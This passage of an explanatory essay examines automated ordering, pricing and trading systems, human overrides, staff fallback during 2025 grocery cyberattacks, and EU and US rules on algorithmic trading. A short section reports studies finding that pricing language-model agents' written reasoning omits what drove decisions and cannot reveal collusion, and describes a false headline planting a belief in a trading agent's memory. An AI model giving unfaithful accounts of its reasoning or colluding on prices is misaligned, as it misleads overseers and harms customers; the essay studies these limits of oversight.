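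A buyer who sees only an order for 350 units has little to compare it with. If the policy must first output a target stock level, as Alibaba's does, the screen can also show, for example, a target of 1,050 units for the next nine days and 700 units already on hand or on order. That target would cover sales of about 117 units a day. If the product sells 60 a day and no promotion is coming, the target is probably wrong. If the target looks reasonable but a supplier has just cancelled a delivery of 200, the stock record is wrong. The buyer can tell these two errors apart without knowing how the network arrived at 1,050.

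A single stock target suits some goods better than others. A hundred yoghurts that expire tonight and a hundred that last a week count equally towards total stock, but they call for different orders. In simulations of products that spoil after two periods, Maggiar and colleagues found that an unrestricted network earned 23% more than a standard target formula, but the best target, chosen using the true pattern of demand, earned 0.7% more than the network. Requiring a readable target may therefore reduce earnings only slightly, even for fresh food, although a real shop has to find a good target without knowing the true pattern of demand.

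A language-model agent can write out its reasons in plain English, but the model generates that text too, and it may omit what changed the decision. Lee and Park (2026) compared pricing models' written reasoning with their behaviour in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that reading the reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks a trading agent's own account of a decision as the weakest kind of evidence, below order logs, reruns of the decision and outside records such as a broker's statement. In the paper's invented example, a false headline reports an upgrade of a company's shares, and an agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. The agent buys 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. It may be correct that it bought because of the upgrade, but this explanation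 does not reveal that the headline was false. The broker's records also show 2,800 shares, while the agent's show 3,000.

A reviewer can test whether a news headline influenced an agent's decision to buy by rerunning the decision many times with the headline and many times without it. A single rerun is not enough because a language model may respond differently to identical inputs. If the agent bought in 70 of 100 reruns with the headline and in 20 of 100 without it, the headline clearly made a purchase more likely, but the agent might still have made the original purchase without it.

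### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

The networks that Maggiar and colleagues trained generally ordered less when stock was higher, but not in some situations that were rare in training. These exceptions hardly affected average results because those situations were also rare in the tests. They could matter much more to a retailer if growth or changing demand made such situations common.

Maggiar and colleagues then retrained networks with a penalty for breaking this rule and related ones, such as the rule that one extra unit in stock should reduce the order by no more than one unit. The average result ranged from 0.07% better to 0.26% worse, depending on the lead time and the size of the penalty, so making the networks more predictable barely affected their performance. The penalty applied only in situations that arose during training, so it does not guarantee sensible orders in others.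 Before using such a network, a retailer could enter stock levels from zero to far above normal and check that orders never rise as stock rises.

Past performance can be a poor guide to how language-model agents will behave. Ren and colleagues cite *Profit Mirage*, in which trading agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51% to 62% when the agents were tested on dates after the models' training data ended. The models had probably learned some of the earlier outcomes from their training text, so their good results on old data partly reflected memory. In another study they cite, an agent set different prices when the same market data was presented differently, whereas a conventional formula would have given the same answer. Suppliers can also update a model after a firm has tested it, so the firm may be using an untested version.

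### Finding the cause of a failure

Investigators could trace the electricity auction failure of June 2024 to one software upgrade because the failure began inside one company's system. CFTC staff named no root cause for the negative oil price of April 2020, which resulted from the decisions of many traders. Removing any one trader might have changed very little.

Systems made up of several language-model agents can cause the same difficulty inside a single firm. Ren and colleagues report that on a test using records of failed runs, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. If one agent forecasts demand, another picks a supplier and a third places the order, the firm might learn that the forecasting agent was at fault but not which of its steps to correct. The test did not involve trading or ordering, so success rates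 for those tasks could differ.

Better records would help, but they would have to include what information the agent had and when, which version of the model was running, what was in its memory and who approved the decision. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Firms may keep fuller records than researchers publish. They have to start keeping them before a failure, because some of this information can't be recovered later.

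### Ordering food by hand

Between April and June 2025, cyberattacks hit three companies that supply or sell groceries. Each company took systems offline to contain the attack, so staff had to do much of the work of the ordering programs, even though those programs had not made a mistake.

United Natural Foods (UNFI) supplies 30,000 grocery stores in North America (Distribution Strategy Group, *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025*, 2025). After a cyberattack, it had taken some systems offline by 9 June, and the next day a photographer found empty shelves at a Whole Foods shop in New York (Fortune, 2025). UNFI used what it called "manual workarounds" to fill orders (UNFI, 2025). Most of its warehouses were shipping again by 13 June, before it could accept electronic orders. The ordering system was back by 26 June, but UNFI described deliveries only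 as "more normalized", so some stores were probably short of goods for more than two weeks.

MIT CTL (2025), a logistics research centre, reports that UNFI's fulfilment systems stopped for almost ten days and that the disruption cost at least $350 million in sales. UNFI sold just under $32 billion of goods that year, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the loss equals about four days of average sales. The disruption lasted much longer than that, so UNFI must have kept much of its trade going.

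Co-op, a British grocer, detected the attack on its systems on 25 April and shut down the affected ones a week later. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), its managers said that shops stayed open and could take payments, but for two weeks the company relied on back-up plans to order food, and depot staff worked manually. Some shelves emptied. Co-op had paper-based procedures ready, but its general counsel told MPs that the key question was how often a firm tests them. When deciding which shops to supply first, managers gave special attention to "lifeline" stores in places such as the Scottish islands, where customers have no other shop nearby. An ordering program that weighed only lost profit would not have given these stores special attention. Co-op (2026) estimated that its response to the attack reduced the year's revenue by £285 million and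 profit by £107 million across all its businesses, which include funerals and legal services.

Marks and Spencer (M&S) provides the clearest evidence of what manual ordering costs. After it disconnected its warehouse systems, staff took over forecasting, ordering and replenishment. According to M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025), food sales still rose by 7.8% in that half-year. But the operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%, largely because staff allocated stock by hand and the company had to discount or throw away more of it. On food sales of roughly £4.5 billion, the 3.1-point fall is worth about £140 million, though new taxes and levies may explain part of the fall. The damage was temporary, and food profit for the full year was £444.5 million, compared with £491.8 million the year before (M&S, 2026).

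M&S initially expected the attack to reduce profit by about £300 million before insurance. Much of that came from clothing and homeware, because the company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. The £300 million therefore doesn't measure the cost of ordering food by hand.

These companies show that people can keep food moving without the usual software, at least for a few weeks and at considerable expense. Staff at M&S had lost information as well as the software, so the waste there does not prove that they had lost their skills. Even an expert who doesn't know what each shop sold yesterday will send too many sandwiches to some shops and too few to others.

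M&S's chairman told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that shop staff had to work in ways they had not used for 30 years. He said banks pay for several layers of back-up systems, but a retailer can't really afford to, so it has to be ready to go back to clipboards.

### Do unused skills fade?

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails. Operators who only watch a process stop practising, their knowledge becomes harder to recall, and they lose track of the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants manually would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what was happening, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. The process is also harder to control than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

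The first people to supervise an automated system may cope because they used to do the job themselves. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. M&S's chairman could remember using clipboards, but a buyer who joins a retailer today may never have ordered without software.

Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. Suppose a supplier delivers a little later each month, and an ordering program compensates by holding more stock. The shelves stay full, so nobody notices until the supplier misses a delivery. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor unusual changes like this and make their own failures obvious. She also recommended regular practice by hand or on a simulator, and noted that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice. For practice, a retailer's buyers could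 order one product category on paper for a day each month.

Recent evidence that AI erodes skills is thin and comes mostly from other fields. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. That study followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, they found growths in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that critics pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures did not fall significantly. It adds that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way.

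A before-and-after comparison is also the wrong test. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes comparing how people perform after using an algorithm with how they would have performed if they had never had one. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes an experiment closer to this, in which school students who had practised with an unrestricted AI tutor later scored below classmates who had never used it. But that result concerns failing to learn a skill rather than losing one. Bainbridge's argument remains plausible for ordering staff, and the M&S case is consistent with it, but neither shows how quickly their skills fade.

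Singh and colleagues also analyse why a firm might let staff skills decline. Keeping people involved is expensive when software does the job better, and it pays off as a fallback only if the software fails. Suppose a two-week outage costs a retailer £5 million a day with unpractised staff and £4 million a day with practised staff. Practice saves £14 million per outage. If the chance of an outage is 5% a year, practice is worth £700,000 a year to the firm, but at 1% only £140,000. As its systems become more reliable, the firm has less reason to prepare for the failures that remain. This calculation also leaves out the harm to customers, which is high for an islander with only one shop.

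### Hayek's reply

Perhaps understanding matters less than all this suggests, because nobody has ever understood how a whole market arrives at its prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), where he argued against central planning. Knowledge of what people need and can supply is scattered among millions of people, and no one could collect it all, but prices let people act on it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

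A program that buys less tin when the price rises has the same role as a human buyer. Experienced buyers can't always explain their hunches either, and Hayek valued practical knowledge that does not fit into statistics. Competition can also eliminate bad programs without anyone reading their code, because a firm that keeps ordering the wrong goods loses money.

But Hayek was describing a market that was opaque as a whole but made up of people who knew their own circumstances. A miller who bought extra wheat usually knew why, so anyone puzzled by a jump in the price could ask millers and piece together an answer. If the buyers are learned policies whose owners cannot explain the purchases, asking the owners will not explain the price.

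Separate people also tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose 100 buyers each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 units. The error in their combined order has a standard deviation of 20 × √100 = 200 units. If all 100 rely on the same program and it makes the same error for each of them, the standard deviation is 20 × 100 = 2,000 units, which is much harder for a supplier to absorb. This is a reason to worry about many firms using one vendor's software, even if the software is more accurate than the average buyer.

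Competition eliminates only the mistakes that cost the program's owner money. A retailer that bears the loss when its yoghurt goes unsold can judge its ordering program by the results and may not need to know how it works. But competition may spread pricing software that keeps fuel margins high, because the station profits while drivers pay more. It may also spread an ordering program that saves a retailer money by sending its supplier very uneven orders. In such cases the owner has little reason to look for an explanation, and the people who lose money usually can't get the records they would need to find one.

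## Do people improve automated decisions when they can overrule them?

A shop manager who has just heard about next Saturday's school fair can correct an order for flour without understanding the program that generated it. Overrides should help when the person has information the system lacks or the system leaves out an important cost. They should hurt when the person is too optimistic, has different incentives from the firm, or mistakes random variation for a trend.

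An override does not have to be right most of the time to be worthwhile. Suppose it gains €10 when right and loses €6 when wrong. If p is the chance of being right, the average result is

10p − 6(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 6/16, or 37.5%. If checking the order takes €1 of the buyer's time, p has to be above about 44%.

The threshold is higher if large errors are disproportionately expensive. Suppose a program always forecasts sales of 100, and actual sales are equally likely to be 90 or 110. A buyer who changes the forecast by 10 either removes the error or doubles it. If the cost grows with the square of the error, the buyer has to pick the right direction more than 75% of the time to reduce the average cost. For a change of 5, the buyer has to be right more than 62.5% of the time.

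### Costs the program ignored

Supermarket managers have had good reasons to overrule an ordering system. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, compared the system's proposals with managers' actual orders for 19,417 item-store combinations across five stores. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. The system did not account for the work of handling goods in the store. For example, if staff can shelve 300 cases a day and the system orders 200 for Wednesday and 400 for Friday, moving 100 cases to Wednesday gets everything onto the shelves on time.

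Van Donselaar and colleagues inferred these reasons from the kinds of product that managers moved, so the evidence about motives is indirect. They also designed a method that learns from managers' changes and applies similar ones automatically. This method spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. It may therefore be better to change the program when people keep making the same override.

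Overrides can also make up for a crude forecast. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) studied a chain that introduced ordering recommendations based on a simple moving average in some shops but not others. Service levels improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering. Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended, saying they expected increases in demand that it had not yet detected. But the comparison measures the combined effect of the system and the managers, so it does not show how much the overrides contributed.

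### New and old car parts

An experiment at a US car parts retailer isolated the effect of overrides. The retailer's program recommended removing poorly selling products from shops, and buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

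Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* that buyers at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% overall when they overrode its automated stocking program. For products new to the market, however, their overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The program had little sales history for these products, but buyers could ask suppliers which parts were selling. Manufacturers that supply dealerships learn this early, because car owners usually get replacement parts through a dealership while their cars are under warranty. Most of the retailer's products were older, and buyers who overrode the program to keep those on the shelf usually had no such advantage.

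Choi, Forker and colleagues also studied stocking decisions at a car parts retailer and describe the results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. In one product category, managers overrode 48% of the program's recommendations, and 38% of all decisions were overrides they probably should not have made. This implies that only about one override in five was right. For the overrides to break even, a good one would have to gain, on average, nearly four times as much as a bad one lost.

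Choi and colleagues conclude that managers chose effectively when to step in, because they overrode more often for new products and products with volatile demand. But the differences were small. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode 48% of recommendations for the older part, they would override about 50% for the new one. Their judgement may have been better for new parts, but they overrode recommendations for older parts almost as often.

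Pressure from shop owners also affected these decisions. When managers overrode a recommendation, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company-owned shops and 37% of the time for independently owned ones, where they often left out a part that would probably have sold. Managers reported that independent owners were more careful with cash and saw the program as a sales ploy. The overrides were bad for sales, but an owner who has to pay for unsold parts may reasonably want to stock fewer parts.

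### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has tested letting managers override its automated discounts. Its program chooses a discount for each product in each country, and managers can increase the discount but not reduce it. The managers know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they always apply the same discount in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. Three of its four authors worked for Zalando.

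The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the commercial risk, Zalando included only the half of overrides with the worst forecast profit margins relative to those at the program's prices. It blocked these overrides for a random selection of product groups without telling the managers who had proposed them. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and Zalando blocked every override in the treated groups. The table shows the effect on products that managers had tried to discount.

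| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worst-ranked half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: worse-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% figure looks more dramatic than it is because the total used for comparison was small. With the managers' discounts, some of these products would have made profits and others losses, which partly offset each other. The second experiment is more informative about overrides in general. Blocking all overrides did not increase profit, and the better-ranked half of them clearly helped the company.

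These results suggest that Zalando could let the better-ranked overrides through and block the rest. The ranking relies on the company's own forecasts, though, so Zalando could block an override by a manager who correctly expects a trend that the forecasts miss. Both experiments were also short. A coat that doesn't sell in two weeks may need a bigger discount later, and profit over that period may not include that cost.

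### Human buyers in a crisis

Alibaba's experience during the pandemic suggests that an automated system can order better than people even during a rare event, when human takeover might seem most useful. From August 2020 to November 2021, the company compared human buyers with an earlier learned ordering system whose decisions were final. *AI vs. human buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system had lower stockout rates and held less stock than the buyers.

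During major disruptions, products that people managed had both larger orders and more stockouts, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. Large orders took longer to arrive. In an example from one of the researchers, doubling an order lengthens the lead time by 30% and reduces the share that the supplier delivers by 20%. If a product normally takes ten days to arrive and the warehouse has ten days' stock, a buyer who doubles the order has none for three days. The automated system could learn this pattern from past deliveries.

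The comparison may partly reflect differences between products. Alibaba came to use the system for slow-moving products and had people concentrate on its top sellers, which run out sooner when customers rush to buy. People also still dealt with suppliers and managed products with frequent promotions. The results are good evidence that buyers can panic, but weaker evidence of how much better the system was.

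Zalando (2026) reports a larger advantage for software in ordering. In a simulation of about two million products over a year, its program's decisions led to 22% higher sales than professionals' decisions. A simulation has to estimate what customers would have bought if more had been in stock, so this is weaker evidence than the pricing experiments.

### Do people step in at the right time?

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field study of store managers using an automated ordering system, found that managers delayed orders the system recommended, rushed to place orders it had not recommended, and inflated quantities. Their overrides did the most harm when the system was accurate, and they followed it more readily when it was inaccurate. The study calls this the "compliance trap". It suggests that managers rely on the system when demand is hard to predict, which is also when the system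 does worst.

In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer's switch to an AI forecasting system, along with two laboratory experiments. Planners made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, but they reacted more strongly to errors from a system labelled AI than to equally large errors from a traditional one. A company that adopts AI could therefore see larger overrides even if its forecasts are no worse than before.

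Findings also differ on how uncertainty affects the value of human judgment. Choi and colleagues found that managers add value when demand is volatile, whereas Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that people help most when uncertainty is low and the forecast is long-range. This may be because people can reduce uncertainty that comes from facts missing from the data, such as a supplier's knowledge of a new part, but not uncertainty that comes from variation nobody can predict.

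People often see patterns that are not there. Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim (2016), in *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels*, examined changes that four logistics staff made to base-stock levels for about 1,800 electronics spare parts. Staff usually justified a change by saying that demand was rising or falling, but in 21% to 24% of cases demand had not moved in the direction they perceived. In simulations, the changes had a small effect, and reductions worked better than increases. Optimism was also a problem at a large European grocer. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes an analysis of 30 million forecasts there, in which human changes did not improve accuracy on average.

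McKinley and colleagues advise planners to step in only when they know about a special event missing from the system's data, such as a strike at a supplier, a storm or a competitor's shortage. This fits most of the field evidence. A buyer can write down such an event and a colleague can check it, but a feeling that sales are picking up is much harder to check.

### Approving without looking

People can also intervene too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, either by following a bad recommendation or by missing a problem the system did not flag. In Choi and colleagues' study, managers correctly overrode the system in roughly 10% of decisions and failed to intervene in about another 10% where they might have improved the result. They therefore corrected only about half of the recommendations that needed changing, even though they overrode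 far too many others.

Reviewers may also lack the time to look properly. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the public policy researcher Ben Green says that people who oversee algorithms often have many cases and a tight schedule. At Zalando, pricing managers approved or rejected other managers' discounts in batches that could contain thousands of products. They checked whether the overall discount level suited the country, not whether each price made sense. This can control total spending on discounts, but a second person's approval is weak evidence that any single price is right.

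A low override rate does not show whether reviewers are paying attention. If one order in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything makes the correct decision 99.5% of the time. A firm could test reviewers by secretly adding 50 faulty orders to the queue and intercepting any they approve. If reviewers caught 20, the firm would know that they miss about 60% of errors of that kind.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies rely on. The policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of human review makes a system seem safe enough to adopt.

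Suppose an agency's staff make 50 harmful errors a month without software. The software makes 100, and reviewers catch 30 of them, so 70 remain. Reviewing the software's decisions helps, but citizens would have been better off if the agency had never adopted it. If the agency would not have adopted it without a rule requiring human review, the rule contributed to the harm.

One reply is that removing the reviewers would not improve the software. If the agency would have adopted it anyway, catching 30 errors is worthwhile. People can also be better reviewers than Green's general conclusion suggests. In one exception Green notes, child-welfare staff were more likely to disregard a risk score when the software had miscalculated it. A retailer also gets better feedback than many government agencies. It soon learns whether the flour it ordered has sold, while an agency that wrongly refuses somebody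 a benefit may never find out. But the car parts buyers' overrides show that feedback alone is not enough.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human review works, and the public could examine both before the system was used. The Zalando experiments are a commercial example of the kind of evidence this would require, although they measured only the effect on the company.

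### What profit leaves out

A change that increases a company's profit can harm its customers. When Zalando blocked all overrides, prices of the affected products rose by about 15%, so customers lost discounts that managers wanted to give them. A filling station manager who refuses a price rise recommended by pricing software may cost the owner money and save drivers money. That override would look like a mistake in an experiment that measured only the owner's profit.

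An override may also protect fairness, as when Co-op gave priority to island shops during a cyberattack on the company. Other overrides may protect safety. A buyer who stops selling a food because of suspected contamination loses sales immediately, but the illness this prevents may never appear in the company's accounts.

Ordinary weeks are also a poor test of whether overrides help in a crisis. Suppose letting buyers override a system costs a retailer €10,000 in an ordinary year but saves €1 million in a crisis that has a 5% chance of happening each year. The average net benefit is about €40,000 a year, but a 12-month experiment has a 95% chance of measuring only the cost.

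This calculation assumes that people do better than the system in a crisis, but Alibaba's buyers did not. The system there still had reliable data on stock and deliveries, however. If a cyberattack corrupts the stock records, a person who can see the shelf has better information than the program. A retailer can therefore have good reason to restrict routine overrides but still let staff stop the system.

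### Better ways to use human judgement

The evidence most favours letting people contribute what they know before the program decides. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report an experiment at a spare parts chain with 24 merchants and 17,476 products. Merchants could change the demand forecast before the inventory algorithm used it. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with automation alone. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's earlier experiment, overriding the final decision reduced profitability, but the two experiments differed in other ways too, so timing may not explain the different results.

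Changing the forecast may work better than changing the order because the program still accounts for stock already on the way. In the earlier warehouse example, the program forecast sales of 900 units and ordered 250. A buyer who knows that a festival will add 100 sales can raise the forecast to 1,000, and the program then orders 350. A buyer who changes the order directly has to keep track of earlier orders that haven't arrived, and players of the Beer Game did this badly. Syntetos and colleagues also concluded that changing stock targets brings less benefit than changing forecasts.

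Even so, changing the forecast helps only if the buyer's information outweighs the noise that the change adds. Kesavan and colleagues express this as

change in error variance = variance of people's changes + 2 × covariance of those changes with the program's error.

The program's error is its forecast minus actual demand, so the covariance between that error and people's changes is negative when people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the experiment, people's changes added 2,361 to the variance, but their tendency to correct errors removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770.

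The tenth of products with the highest gross margin (unit sales times profit per unit) accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain from merchants' changes, and the top fifth accounted for 97%. The changes reduced profit on some products with lower margins. Yet merchants changed about 80% of forecasts for established products, regardless of margin. Limiting changes to the top fifth might have kept nearly all of the benefit with much less work. This estimate comes from the experiment's own results, so a company should test it on new data before relying on it.

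Asking for people's forecasts may also make them more willing to follow the program. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi ran an experiment at a drinks vending machine business whose workers were reluctant to follow advice about which products to stock. They became more willing when the algorithm included their own forecasts. Greater willingness is useful only if the advice is good. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* uses human judgement to train the forecasting model, and this method produced more accurate forecasts than established ways of combining the two.

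Reviewing selected cases is the next most promising design. Zalando's results suggest that a company could accept the overrides its forecasts rank highly. It could ask for a written reason for the others instead of blocking them automatically. Syntetos and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people who had to give reasons made fewer unnecessary changes without making fewer useful ones. Reviewers should also see a random sample of decisions, because a program may fail to flag a case when its own data are wrong.

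None of these experiments directly tested human control of the objective function. The case for it rests on overrides, which can show what the objective leaves out. The supermarket managers moved orders because the system ignored handling work, so adding that work to the objective would deal with the problem in every store at once. A mistake in the objective would also affect every store, so changing it deserves far more scrutiny than changing a single order.

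## What human oversight does the law require?

The law leaves a retailer largely free to decide whether its buyers may overrule an ordering program. A firm whose program trades oil futures on a European exchange has less freedom. It must test the program, monitor it as it trades and be able to cancel all its orders at once. Four sets of rules matter most:

| Rules | Systems covered | Testing and reporting | Who must be able to stop the system | Who answers to the regulator |
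|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial rules | Programs that trade commodity derivatives | Tests before use and after major changes, yearly self-assessment | The trading firm, and the exchange in some cases | The trading firm, even if it bought the software |
| EU energy rules (REMIT) | Programs that trade wholesale electricity and gas | Tests, notice to regulators | The firm needs limits and a plan for failures, but the rules name no kill function | The trading firm |
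| US principles of 2020 | Electronic orders on futures exchanges | The exchange reports significant disruptions | The exchange, which must screen every order | Mainly the exchange |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | AI safety components in electricity, gas, heating and water supply | Assessment before sale | The people assigned to oversee the system | The supplier for the design, the user for the oversight |

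The last column shows whom a regulator can hold to account. It does not cover whether a rancher who lost money in a price spike could legally recover it from a trading firm.

### Trading programs under EU financial rules

EU financial law counts trading as algorithmic if a program determines any part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, includes orders that a program proposes and a trader approves with a click, such as a sale of 200 gas contracts at €31. The rules on algorithmic trading don't apply if the program only points out an opportunity and the trader decides the order's terms and enters it. The rules also bind some exchange members that need no investment licence, which matters for commodities because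 many producers and merchants are exempt from licensing.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out the detailed duties. A firm must test a program away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. Every year the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months.

The firm must test a program again after a material change, but "material" is hard to define when the program keeps learning. ESMA treats retraining as a reason to consider a new test and warns that small adjustments can add up. For example, if each weekly update makes a program's typical order 1% larger, that order will be 68% larger after a year.

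Firms also need automatic limits on the price, size and number of orders. ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which the trader cannot override. A limit on the size of each order does not catch every fault. Suppose a program has to sell 600 contracts in slices of ten, but a fault stops it from recording what it has already sold. Every slice passes a limit of 50 contracts per order, so the program keeps selling unless a check on the running total stops it at 600.

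Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor the program while it trades. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects its programs' decisions. Someone could meet this standard and still be unable to predict what a learned policy will do in a market it has never encountered.

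The firm must have a kill function, a means of immediately cancelling any or all of its unexecuted orders if something goes wrong. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that one decision must be enough to withdraw everything, though the function need not be a single button. The function cannot undo trades. If a faulty program has sold 400 contracts and has orders to sell another 200, the firm can cancel the 200 but still has to buy back the 400 or accept the risk of holding that position. Using the kill function can also destabilise the price if the firm is a large market maker.

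A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend the software without the vendor's consent. A broker that lets clients send orders through its connection must apply its own limits to those orders, even if the clients have limits too.

Firms' compliance has been uneven. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' automatic limits. They found that most firms had built the limits into their trading, but practices differed and were not always robust.

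### Power and gas traders

Contracts for prompt delivery of electricity and gas generally fall outside those financial rules. A separate regulation, REMIT, covers wholesale energy, including trading by the battery programs described earlier. Its 2024 revision (European Union, 2024) added a definition of algorithmic trading that closely follows the financial one. Firms must test and monitor their systems, set trading limits and prepare for failures. They must also tell their national regulator and ACER that they use algorithms, and keep records for five years. The regulator can ask for a description of a firm's strategies, limits and tests. But this part of REMIT is much shorter than the financial rules and leaves most of the detail to the firm.

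Only 671 of 21,169 registered participants, or 3%, have declared that they trade by algorithm, according to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026). ACER contrasts this with how common such trading has become. On EPEX SPOT, automated systems accounted for 70% of the volume traded in 2024, up from 44% in 2020.

But the 3% figure overstates the problem, because most registered firms rarely trade on exchanges or through brokers. Only 2,812 firms traded that way in the first quarter of 2026. If all the declared firms were among them, they would make up 24%, and a quarter of the firms could easily account for 70% of the volume. Some firms have probably failed to declare, but these figures cannot show how many.

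In 2024 Spain's regulator penalised three companies whose bots had allegedly flooded the intraday market with orders that did not meet the exchange's basic requirements. The exchange queued valid orders first-come, first-served. These invalid orders allegedly slowed its system, so that the companies' genuine offers were first in the queue when new capacity to France opened up, and they could sell to the best-paying buyers. The decisions were open to appeal.

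In March 2023 the exchange began to rank the queue by price instead, which removed much of the reward for being first. The change applied to every trader at once and did not require proof of what any program's owner intended.

ACER is adapting its surveillance to this kind of trading and described the changes in an August report (ACER, 2026). It tracks how many orders traders submit for each completed trade, a ratio that has risen steadily in intraday electricity and much faster in the main Dutch gas contract. From 29 October 2027, reports of standard electricity and gas trades will also have to identify the algorithm involved. At present an investigator may know which company placed an order but not which of its programs did. ACER's *Main takeaways* (2026) reports that 73% of 70 voters at a June workshop agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated surveillance, including AI.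 The voters had chosen to attend, so the vote is weak evidence of what the wider industry thinks.

ACER can investigate cross-border cases, but only national regulators can fine a company for breaking the rules. In the year to March 2026, ACER notified them of 25 instances of suspicious behaviour. Published fines over about the same period totalled just over €1.2 million, most of it from one Spanish decision.

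### The American dispute over source code

The United States came close to adopting detailed rules like Europe's. In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required trading firms to install risk controls, report on them every year and keep their source code available for inspection like other business records.

The code provision caused the longest-lasting dispute. Trading firms worried that their code, which is among their most valuable property, would not stay confidential. The CFTC (2016) replied that it had never meant to collect everyone's code routinely, and it revised the proposal so that officials could see code only through a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners, not by staff. The revision also replaced the annual reports with a simpler certification. Some critics had estimated that thousands of traders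 would have to register, so the CFTC added a minimum trading volume, which it expected to reduce the number of firms covered to about 120.

Source code is most useful after an incident, when investigators know whose program to examine. It is less useful for routine supervision because one firm's code does not show how other firms' programs will respond. To examine a learned policy, investigators would also need the trained network and the data it received. The 2016 compromise therefore gave up little of the code's practical value, as long as the commissioners could approve a request before firms changed or lost the relevant records.

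On 25 June 2020, the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal despite the compromise (IATP, 2020). That December they adopted three short principles, which require an exchange to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to run its own automatic checks on every electronic order, and to tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

The Futures Industry Association, a trade group, favored this approach, arguing that a prescriptive list of controls can become obsolete as markets change. Exchanges also see every order on their platforms and can adjust a limit within hours. A federal rule may take years to amend, and Regulation AT spent about four and a half years as a proposal.

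IATP objected that the principles let each exchange decide what counts as a disruption and did not explain how the CFTC would check compliance. It also pointed out that some detailed rules stay useful as technology changes. An exchange will always need to know who sent an order, and whether a person or a program generated it, so that it can stop one faulty program without halting everyone's trading.

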